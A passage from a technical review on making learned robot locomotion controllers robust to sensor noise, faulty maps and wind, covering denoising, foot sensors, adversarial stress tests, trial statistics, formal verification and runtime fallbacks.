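| Clean images (WMP) | 74% | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Noisy images | 77% | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Noisy images and alignment | 81% | – | – | – |
| Noisy images and clean target | 82% | – | – | – |
| DAWN (all of these) | 88% | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Exposure to noise alone helped little. Adding the clean target improved on this by 5.7 percentage points, adding alignment by 4.6, and adding both by 11.5. Doubling the noise lowered DAWN's performance by 6.5 points and WMP's by 17.5.

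On the real robot, all three controllers did about equally well indoors. Outdoors, where sunlight interferes with the camera's infrared light, DAWN succeeded in 21 of 30 trials on the hardest obstacles, compared with 16 for noisy training and 14 for clean training. This lead is modest given so few trials. WMP is also designed to run with filters, but no robot in the trials had well-tuned ones. The trials therefore show that DAWN can work without hand-tuned filters, but not whether it works better than a controller that has them.

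#### Noise of the wrong kind

Training a robot against one kind of image fault can leave it unable to cope with another. In *REDACT*, Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a standard image network on clean images and on four kinds of corruption, then tested each version on all four. The table gives the success rates of these versions and of their own method, REDACT, for a simulated quadruped on ramps, gaps, hurdles and steps.

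| Training images | False pixels | Gaussian noise | Missing patches | Hanging vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, clean | 9% | 37% | 4% | 38% |
| With false pixels | 87% | 84% | 13% | 47% |
| With Gaussian noise | 66% | 86% | 17% | 41% |
| With missing patches | 36% | 72% | 69% | 41% |
| With a hanging vine | 2% | 25% | 4% | 83% |
| REDACT, clean | 91% | 93% | 48% | 66% |

False pixels and Gaussian noise both scatter errors over the whole image, and training on either helped the robot handle the other. The robot handled scattered errors worse after training with the vine than after training on clean images.

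REDACT divides the image into 24 regions and learns to predict a code for the whole scene from each one. On the robot, it discards regions whose predictions are unusually far from the median of the others. The threshold is based only on clean images, so nobody has to anticipate the fault. Discarding regions raised success with the vine from 39% to 66%. It didn't help against Gaussian noise, which affects all regions alike, so REDACT's high score against that noise comes from a better image network. For the same reason, a fault that changes the whole image evenly, as fog or snow might, could go undetected.

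In a real forest, a Unitree Go2 with REDACT crossed logs in seven of ten trials at each of two sites. One site had fallen timber nearby, and the other had vegetation and a leaning tree in view. Some of the difficulty was mechanical, because the curved logs were slippery and roots tripped the robot.

A cleaned image can also look convincing but be wrong. If a pit is completely hidden, a denoiser can only fill the space with terrain that was common in training. *CAP* describes this problem for robots that lose vision for a long time on unfamiliar ground. Its training sometimes removes or scrambles the visual code so that the policy doesn't depend on it entirely.

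### Cleaning the signals from the body

Joint encoders and gyroscopes are noisy too, and blind robots depend on them completely. Shen and colleagues apply the same idea to proprioception in DAMP. A recurrent network on the Noetix N2 humanoid compresses noisy joint and IMU signals into a code z, and a decoder has to reconstruct the simulator's state s from it:

L = ‖s̃ − s‖² + λ ‖z‖₁

Here s̃ is the reconstruction, and the second term favours codes with few active entries. The state includes the robot's velocity, friction, motor strength, foot contacts and nearby terrain heights, so the network has to infer quantities that no sensor on the robot measures. The decoder is used only in simulation, as in DAWN.

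In simulation, where terrain gets harder whenever the robot succeeds, DAMP reached an average terrain level of 5.8 on stairs. Removing the reconstruction loss lowered this to 3.4, while removing the reward for human-like movement lowered it only to 4.7. The ranking was similar on slopes and rough ground. On the real robot, with 20 trials per terrain and difficulty, the version without the reconstruction loss again did worst. The N2 also completed the 100-metre obstacle course at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games.

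These results support using the loss, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from denoising. The loss also trains the network to estimate velocity and terrain, which would help even with perfect sensors. To separate the two effects, the team would have to raise the sensor noise while keeping the terrain fixed.

### Finding invisible obstacles by collision

A robot with an inaccurate map may also choose the wrong route. If a glass wall is missing from the map, a conventional planner keeps steering into it. In *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a navigation policy that sends velocity commands to ANYmal's walking controller. The policy receives body acceleration and joint torques along with the map. In training, half the obstacles and pits were missing from the map.

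The team trained the policy directly with reinforcement learning instead of having it imitate a teacher, because a teacher with a perfect map would avoid every obstacle and never demonstrate how to bump into one and step around it. They also pulled the policy's internal features toward those of a critic that had the true map.

| Hazards in the map | Trained with half missing | Trained with none missing | Conventional planner |
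|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, all | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Obstacles, half | 92% | 54% | 61% |
| Obstacles, none | 84% | 33% | 53% |
| Pits, all | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pits, half | 93% | 74% | 77% |
| Pits, none | 93% | 57% | 57% |

The figures are the shares of simulated robots that reached their target within 18 seconds. With a perfect map, the planner did slightly better, partly because it received a larger map. On a real ANYmal whose map omitted the obstacles, the learned policy bumped into them, sidestepped and reached the target, while the planner always got stuck.

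This works when touching the hazard is harmless. ANYmal could climb out of the test pits, but it would not survive finding a cliff this way. The policy also can't handle the opposite fault, when the map shows obstacles that don't exist. It avoids them anyway, so tall grass or a low branch could block the robot's path.

### Measuring the ground from the foot

The stair example went wrong because the robot had to combine a map, its estimated position and its joint angles to work out how far its foot was from the ground. A sensor in the foot measures that distance directly, so a shifted map doesn't affect the reading. Fan and colleagues fitted infrared sensors to ANYmal's feet. Each sensor divides a 45-degree field of view into 16 zones and reports the nearest distance in each zone 60 times a second. From 20 centimetres up, the view is about 17 centimetres wide, and each zone is about 4 centimetres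 wide.

This arrangement tolerated the joint-angle and velocity errors described earlier. It was also more robust than a terrain map when the team changed the length of the robot's lower legs by up to 20% without giving the controller the new length.

Using only these sensors and proprioception, the real robot crossed gaps of up to 60 centimetres, stepping stones 20 centimetres square and a beam 20 centimetres wide, averaging 0.52 m/s. It held each foot up until it detected a nearby, roughly level surface. The policy ignores anything more than a metre away, so the sensors don't replace a camera for planning a route. Dark or shiny surfaces can weaken the signal, and mud can cover the sensor opening.

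### Choosing a method

| Method | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering by hand | One camera in steady conditions | Needs new settings when light or surfaces change |
| Learned denoising | Partly corrupted images of familiar terrain | Fills hidden ground with a guess |
| Falling back on touch | Useless images on ground a blind robot can cross | Can't cross gaps or avoid the first collision |
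| Slowing down or stopping | Hidden edges | May refuse safe ground |
| Sensors in the feet | Map drift and blocked views near the feet | No view of the route ahead |

The choice depends first on whether the image still contains the information the robot needs. If it does, the robot should keep using the image; the switching controller discarded it and scored zero on gaps and hurdles. If it doesn't, it is better to walk blind on stairs and rough ground, and to stop near a drop. A robot for mixed terrain therefore needs more than one of these methods, and its training has to include each fault they are meant to handle.

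Foot sensors help where the position estimate drifts, because they fail for different reasons than a map does. No optical method finds the ground in tall grass, because cameras, lidars and infrared foot sensors all measure the top of the grass. The robot finds the ground only when a foot goes through, so it needs a gait that keeps it from falling on that first step and a memory that corrects its estimate of the ground height for the next.

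## Testing the finished controller before outdoor use

A policy can do well in training and still fall in conditions that training rarely produced. A simulator finds many such failures cheaply, and hardware trials then show whether the simulator was right. A sensible order for the tests is:

1. Run the controller and a baseline through identical simulated wind and sensor noise.
2. Test every combination of several wind speeds and fault levels.
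3. Raise both beyond the training range until the robot fails.
4. Search for mild disturbances and sensor errors that make it fall.
5. Repeat selected cases on the real robot.

It helps to set the pass criteria before the first test run, and to keep some wind records out of training so that the policy hasn't already adapted to the wind used in the test.

### Matched runs and a grid of conditions

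Suppose two controllers score A and B in the same wind. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Wind that is hard for one controller is usually hard for the other, so the covariance is positive and the difference between their results varies less than it would in separate runs. Al Tasim and Sun matched their 225 flights this way. If the test records only whether the robot fell, the pairs with different outcomes are the ones that help show which controller is better. Suppose the robot fell only with the old controller in eight pairs and only with the new one in one pair. Two equally good controllers would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

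Each source of noise needs its own random-number generator, because otherwise one extra random draw in one run changes every later gust. The simulator should also store the wind as a function of place and time, since the robots in the two runs soon follow different paths.

Each condition needs more than one run, even with matching. Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) found in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* that small changes in a simulated robot's starting state could lead to very different behaviour on the same terrain, so they tested the robot 20 times on each terrain.

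Testing all 25 combinations of five wind speeds and five orientation errors (0, ±1 and ±2 degrees) 300 times each takes 7,500 runs. *PROOF* trained its quadruped with 4,096 simulated robots at once, in episodes of up to 20 seconds. At that scale, all the runs fit in two batches, so computing time is no reason to test wind and sensor faults separately.

### Wind and sensor faults in the same run

Testing wind and sensor errors separately can miss failures that occur when they combine. In a 15 m/s wind, the 35 kg humanoid from the earlier wind calculation shifts its centre of pressure by 8.4 of the 10 centimetres available, so it passes. In still air, a 2-degree error in the orientation estimate makes the robot lean while its sensors read upright. With the centre of mass 0.7 metres up, this lean requires a shift of 2.4 centimetres, so the robot passes this test too. If the wind and the lean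 act in the same direction, the robot needs a shift of 10.8 centimetres, which is more than it has available.

If a false sensor reading makes the robot lean downwind in wind, the shift is 10.8 centimetres, and the robot has to step or fall. The shift is only 6.0 centimetres if the same error makes it lean into the wind. The test grid therefore has to include both signs of each bias, because testing only one could miss the problem.

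Published tests rarely combine wind or pushes with sensor faults. *PROOF* tested a real robot with six kinds of camera fault but no measured pushes, and *ContractionPPO* tested a real robot in a wind tunnel but did not corrupt its sensors. A grid of tests with constant faults also misses errors that a gust causes, so a separate set of runs should start each fault at the peak of a gust.

### Beyond the training range

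Tests inside the training range can't show how much worse conditions can get before the robot fails, so the next step is to increase the wind alone until it does, then the sensor error alone, then both together. If falls become more common gradually, an operator has some warning, but if they increase suddenly, a small forecasting error could be enough to make the robot fall.

*ContractionPPO* reports a rare test in real wind. A Unitree Go1 quadruped held a handstand in a wind tunnel at 4.8, 6.4, 8.0 and 9.6 m/s, although its training included no wind. It stayed within a circle of radius 0.8 m. If we assume a drag area of 0.15 m², the strongest wind pushed it with a force of about 8 N, or 7% of its weight. The paper doesn't report the number of runs, and it didn't test the other controllers in the wind tunnel.

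Its simulated results also need to be read with care. For tests on a moving platform, the table lists no failures in 2,500 episodes, but the text gives an average failure rate of 10%.

### Searching for the worst case

A grid covers only the patterns the engineer thought of. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to search for other failures in finished quadruped controllers. This adversary observes the robot and earns reward when the robot falls. It can falsify the estimated orientation, change the velocity command, and push the robot, but it can't alter the controller.

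The team restricted the adversary to conditions a robot could plausibly meet. In the main tests, orientation errors stayed within 3 degrees. The real estimator's error had peaked at almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, and such errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground. The team also limited how fast each error could change and penalized the adversary for abrupt changes, because it would otherwise jump between extreme values.

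The first controller tested was a simple blind policy for the ANYmal quadruped, which walked at 0.4 m/s under pushes of up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests, including constant forces and short impacts in random directions, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, but the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

People did little better than the random tests. The team gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. Three succeeded, after 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary with similarly limited information and a slower update rate toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds on average.

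The next controller tested was Miki and colleagues' perceptive controller, which had guided a robot up a mountain without a fall. Within the plausible limits, any two of false orientation readings, changed commands and pushes to the feet could together make the robot fall, but none could alone. This is the best available evidence for testing faults in combination.

The team checked the result on a real ANYmal by feeding it false orientations and commands, and stopped each trial before the robot hit the ground. The robot lost its balance in both simulation and reality with errors of up to 3 degrees, but stayed up in both when the team scaled the errors down to 2 degrees.

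The failures also revealed dangers other than sensor errors. On stairs, the adversary turned the robot toward an edge and then toppled it there. Adversaries given different rewards made the robot's body hit a leg or overloaded a knee motor. An adversary rewarded only for minimizing the controller's own reward did not cause falls, because it could lower that reward enough by making the robot walk badly. A search for dangerous failures should therefore reward falls or damage directly.

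#### How much retraining helped

Shi and colleagues then continued training the perceptive policy, with a 5% chance that the adversary would replace the random disturbances. A newly trained adversary could not topple the robot under the retrained policy, even when the team allowed orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot followed commands about as accurately as before, with average tracking error changing by less than 0.01 m/s on all four terrains. The real robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost its balance under the original policy, though the team did not count successes.

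One round of retraining may not be enough. The team deliberately trained a simple policy without sideways pushes, and the first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it left. Retraining fixed that weakness, but a second adversary then exposed a weakness to pushes to the right.

The adversary's 100% success rate doesn't predict how often the robot would fall outdoors, because real gusts aren't timed to the robot's movements. A search that finds no falls doesn't prove that a policy is safe either, because each search tends to settle on one way of causing a fall, and the team did not attack the terrain readings. Their method also caused falls with a hand-designed controller for the Unitree A1, so the problem isn't specific to neural networks.

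### Later searches

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the Unitree G1. The adversary is penalized for every step at which it intervenes, so it learns to intervene at vulnerable moments, such as the transition from flat ground to stairs. A policy retrained against an adversary that intervened constantly became too cautious and did worse in calm conditions than one trained with random disturbances.

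| Training of the simulated G1 | Success under random disturbances | Success under the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Both kinds of disturbance had the same limits, so anyone relying on the 94.4% in the second row would have been overconfident. A newly trained adversary would be a stricter test for the last row, as it was for Shi and colleagues.

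To avoid finding only one weakness, Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues searched for terrains that make a controller fail and kept the hardest one for each combination of failure types, such as stumbling, drifting sideways or hitting the ground hard. For the biped Cassie, the search produced 930 terrains in eight hours on two consumer graphics cards. On one terrain, the robot always veered to the same side as it crossed a platform of a particular width, a case that a tester would be unlikely to try by hand.

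Retraining on these terrains raised Cassie's success on unseen terrain to 95.7%, compared with 87.6% after the same amount of training on hard random terrain. For ANYmal, the figures were 91.4% and 87.6%. All of this took place in simulation, and the search may find terrains that no robot could cross.

Adversarial training may help less against a steady load like wind. In simulations by Maslennikov and colleagues, the TopA biped under constant forces stayed up for an average of 9.7 (presumably seconds) with this training and 8.5 without it, a much smaller gain than it showed under noisy commands.

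### How many trials support a claim

If a robot's true success rate is p, it succeeds in all of n independent trials with probability p^n. The usual 95% interval takes its lower limit from the value of p that makes this probability 2.5%:

p_low = 0.025^(1/n)

If a robot succeeds in all ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends down to 69%, so it could plausibly still fail almost a third of the time.

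| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 300 of 300 | 98.8% to 100% |

If a robot completes n runs without a fall, its fall rate per run is probably below 3/n. After 300 runs without a fall, the rate could therefore still be about 1%. With 20-second runs, that is one fall every 33 minutes, which is too often for most outdoor work. To support a claim of less than one fall in ten hours, the robot would need about 5,400 such runs without a fall, or 30 hours of walking. That much walking is easy to simulate, but few laboratories can do it with a real robot.

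Papers on real robots often report 5 to 20 trials per condition. In *PROOF*'s stair trials with blurred images, the results were three of five at the lower speed and two of five at the higher. The confidence intervals for these results overlap almost completely, so the trials can't show that speed made a difference.

A few trials can establish a large difference between controllers. In Habel and colleagues' drone flights past four fixed fans, one inner loop completed all ten of its flights and the other completed none of its ten. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are 69% to 100% and 0% to 31%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Choi and colleagues' denoising controller succeeded in 21 of 30 outdoor trials, and the one trained without noise succeeded in 14. Two equally good controllers would differ by at least that much by chance about 12% of the time.

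Zhang and colleagues tested each policy on the real G1 20 times on each of five terrains. On grass, the adversarially trained policy succeeded 19 times and the ordinary one 16 times. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Over all five terrains, the totals were 90 and 64 out of 100, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The evidence that adversarial training helps is therefore much stronger for the five terrains combined than for grass alone. A team needs about 60 trials per controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 70% and 90%.

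These calculations assume independent trials, but ten runs in one afternoon share a battery, floor and calibration. A hundred trials of one trained policy are also weak evidence about the training method, because another training run might produce a worse policy.

The limits apply only to the conditions the test sampled. Shi and colleagues' robot did not fall in 1,000 trials with random pushes, which puts its fall rate under those pushes below about 0.4%, but the adversary toppled the same robot every time. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) also notes that conclusions from simulated tests depend strongly on how representative the sampled conditions are.

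### Moving to the real robot

There are too few hardware trials to repeat the whole grid, so they should check its predictions. Good choices are one easy cell, two cells on either side of the predicted limit, and the mildest failure the search found. Shi and colleagues' trials, which agreed with predictions at 2 and 3 degrees, are a good example because they tested where the robot fails as well as whether it can walk.

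If the results disagree, the engineer should correct the simulator before going on. *PROOF* reports such an error in the simulated motor strength. The manufacturer gives the Go2's maximum joint torque as 45 N·m, but policies trained with that value transferred badly on fast manoeuvres. Lowering the simulated limit to 30 N·m improved the transfer substantially.

Software can add false readings between the sensors and the policy, so the engineer can repeat the same sensor faults on a real robot. Fans can supply wind, either alone or together with these faults. A slack safety line prevents damage without holding the robot up. During the first outdoor trials, an anemometer at body height should record the wind so the engineer can match each run to a cell of the grid.

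### Learned and model-predictive control

The baseline in these tests can be a controller that isn't learned, such as model predictive control (MPC). MPC uses a model of the robot to predict the results of possible actions over a short period, carries out the first part of the best plan, and then plans again. Akki and Chen (2025), in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control*, compared MPC with a PPO policy on a simulated Go1 walking straight ahead at 0.5 m/s. They applied increasing force to the robot's centre of mass until a part other than the feet touched the ground.

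| Direction of push | Largest force, learned policy | Largest force, MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 520 N | 260 N |
| Backward | 950 N | 330 N |
| Sideways, one way | 210 N | 290 N |
| Sideways, the other way | 250 N | 340 N |

The learned policy withstood two to three times as much force as MPC along its path, but MPC withstood over a third more force from the side. Akki and Chen attribute the policy's sideways weakness to its heavy reliance on one joint per leg, while MPC spread the effort over three. The policy used 41% less energy than MPC to cover the same distance, but it struggled to continue after a fall, while MPC could resume walking.

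After a 150 N push lasting 0.2 seconds, the policy recovered about 0.3 seconds sooner when the push was forward or sideways, and 0.3 seconds later when it was backward. The larger forces in the table must have been briefer, because 950 N for 0.2 seconds would accelerate a 12 kg robot to more than 14 m/s, even with friction at the feet. These limits can't be converted into wind speeds unless the duration of each force is known.

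The benchmark doesn't show which approach is better outdoors. It has no steady wind, sensor faults or hardware trials. The MPC planner made its predictions with the same physics engine that ran the test, so its model was far more accurate than any model of a real robot. The learned policy was also at a disadvantage because it trained for only a million steps on flat ground, while *ContractionPPO*'s settings allow about 1.5 billion. The policy walked poorly on slippery and uneven ground, but Akki and Chen did not report MPC's performance on those surfaces.

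A useful follow-up would give both controllers the same noisy state estimates, give MPC a slightly wrong model, and train the policy with the usual randomization. Shi and colleagues' success against MPC suggests that planning alone wouldn't protect a robot from a false orientation estimate.

### What formal verification can guarantee

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every state in a region, not just for the limited number of runs that testing samples. It is already practical for a single decision. The engineer specifies a range for each sensor reading, such as the true value plus or minus the sensor error, and a program calculates limits on the policy's output for every combination of readings within those ranges. If those limits exclude a dangerous action, no sensor error within the ranges can make the policy choose it.

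Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe such single-step checks as the most mature kind. They warn that a policy can pass at every step and still fail, because small errors add up over time. A proof has to cover the physics as well as the policy to rule out falls.

The one-variable robot shows what such a proof would offer. With a gain of 1, its next lean is 0.05x − n + d. If the sensor error n never exceeds δ and the wind's effect d never exceeds D, then

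|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.05 |x(t)| + δ + D

The limit on the lean therefore shrinks toward (δ + D)/0.95, and once the lean is within that value, it stays there. This holds for every combination of wind and sensor error within the stated bounds, whatever their timing.

For more complex systems, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a neural network for V together with a neural controller. A program divides the region of interest into cells and calculates an upper bound on V's change per step in each. If V must fall in every cell, and all states with V below some value c lie inside the region, a robot that starts in one of those states will stay among them.

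They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system. The method needs known equations of motion and a controller that receives the true state. It also leaves out a small area around the target, where V decreases too little to check reliably.

Walking robots are much harder to verify because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Ten slices per variable give 100 cells for a two-variable pendulum, but 10^47 for the 47 observations of the Booster T1. Better programs split cells only where necessary, but the number still grows exponentially in the worst case. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that tracking all possible motions is practical only for controllers with up to hundreds of neurons. *ContractionPPO*'s policy has 896 neurons in its hidden layers, and it also controls a robot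 whose feet make and break contact with the ground.

Policies with memory are harder to verify because the proof must cover every internal state that past observations could have produced. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with uncertain physics and rare events over long periods. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), another survey, finds that many current tools handle only fairly small networks with simple designs.

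*ContractionPPO* claims a guarantee for a walking robot that covers only the states explored in training and assumes the robot never leaves them. Even this limited guarantee doesn't hold. A higher desired rate of convergence, α, makes the stability condition harder to meet, so the theorem's bound should add α, but the printed version subtracts it. As printed, the theorem would certify a toppling pole with no controller if α were large enough. With the correct sign, the bound is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it can't certify anything. The robot's performance in the wind tunnel is still real evidence, but it comes from testing rather than a proof.

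*Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) argues that a model-based controller with formal verification offers stronger assurances when an accurate model exists. Gusts and foot contact are among the hardest things to model, so an accurate model is hard to build for a robot walking in wind.

### Checks and fallback while the robot runs

Testing will miss some failures, so the robot should also check its sensors as it moves. The simplest check compares two measurements of the same quantity. For example, software can add up the gyroscope's readings over half a second and compare the result with the change in estimated tilt, or compare the speed inferred from the legs with the speed from a camera.

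If the two errors are independent, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the difference has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²). An alarm set at three times that value goes off by chance in 0.27% of checks, which at 50 checks a second is a false alarm about every 7 seconds. Requiring five alarms in a row almost eliminates false alarms if the noise is independent from one check to the next, but it delays a real alarm by about a tenth of a second. Real noise persists between checks, so the engineer has to measure the false-alarm rate.

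Wind makes these checks less reliable. The gust in the earlier example, which shifts a quadrotor's accelerometer-based tilt estimate by 9 degrees, would set off a check against the gyroscope even though both sensors work. The alarm threshold should therefore come from runs in strong wind with working sensors.

High uncertainty doesn't always mean a fault. In *PROOF*, the estimated uncertainty rose whenever the robot jumped a gap, because the edge left the camera's view. A safeguard based on uncertainty alone could have switched off vision in mid-jump. *PROOF*'s gate, which doesn't rely only on this estimate, stayed open during jumps with clean images and rejected stripes and reflections that were absent from its training.

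The right response to an alarm depends on the fault and the robot. Slowing down reduces errors from delay and old maps but barely reduces the wind load. A robot walking at 1 m/s into a 15 m/s wind cuts its drag by only 12% if it stops. Crouching helps more against wind. If the 35 kg humanoid lowers the point where the wind acts from 0.7 to 0.5 metres, the shift in its centre of pressure falls from 8.4 to 6.0 centimetres. Its smaller exposed area and the slower wind near the ground reduce the shift further.

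A quadrotor can land, preferably while its position estimate is still good. A standing humanoid falls if its motors switch off, so it needs a backup controller that can bring it down safely.

That backup should depend on fewer sensors than the main policy. If the orientation estimate has failed, another controller that uses it will probably fail too. A slow, well-damped crouch that uses only the joint encoders may still work, although it can't respond to a push. Another approach, called shielding, checks each action against a safety rule and replaces any action that breaks it. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly on small tasks with a limited set of discrete actions or states.

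The engineer should test the switch to the backup separately, under the conditions in which alarms actually occur, such as mid-stride in a gust. A crouch that works when the robot is standing still may fail then. They should then repeat the whole grid with the safeguards active and count both false alarms and missed faults, since an unnecessary crouch on a staircase can cause a fall.
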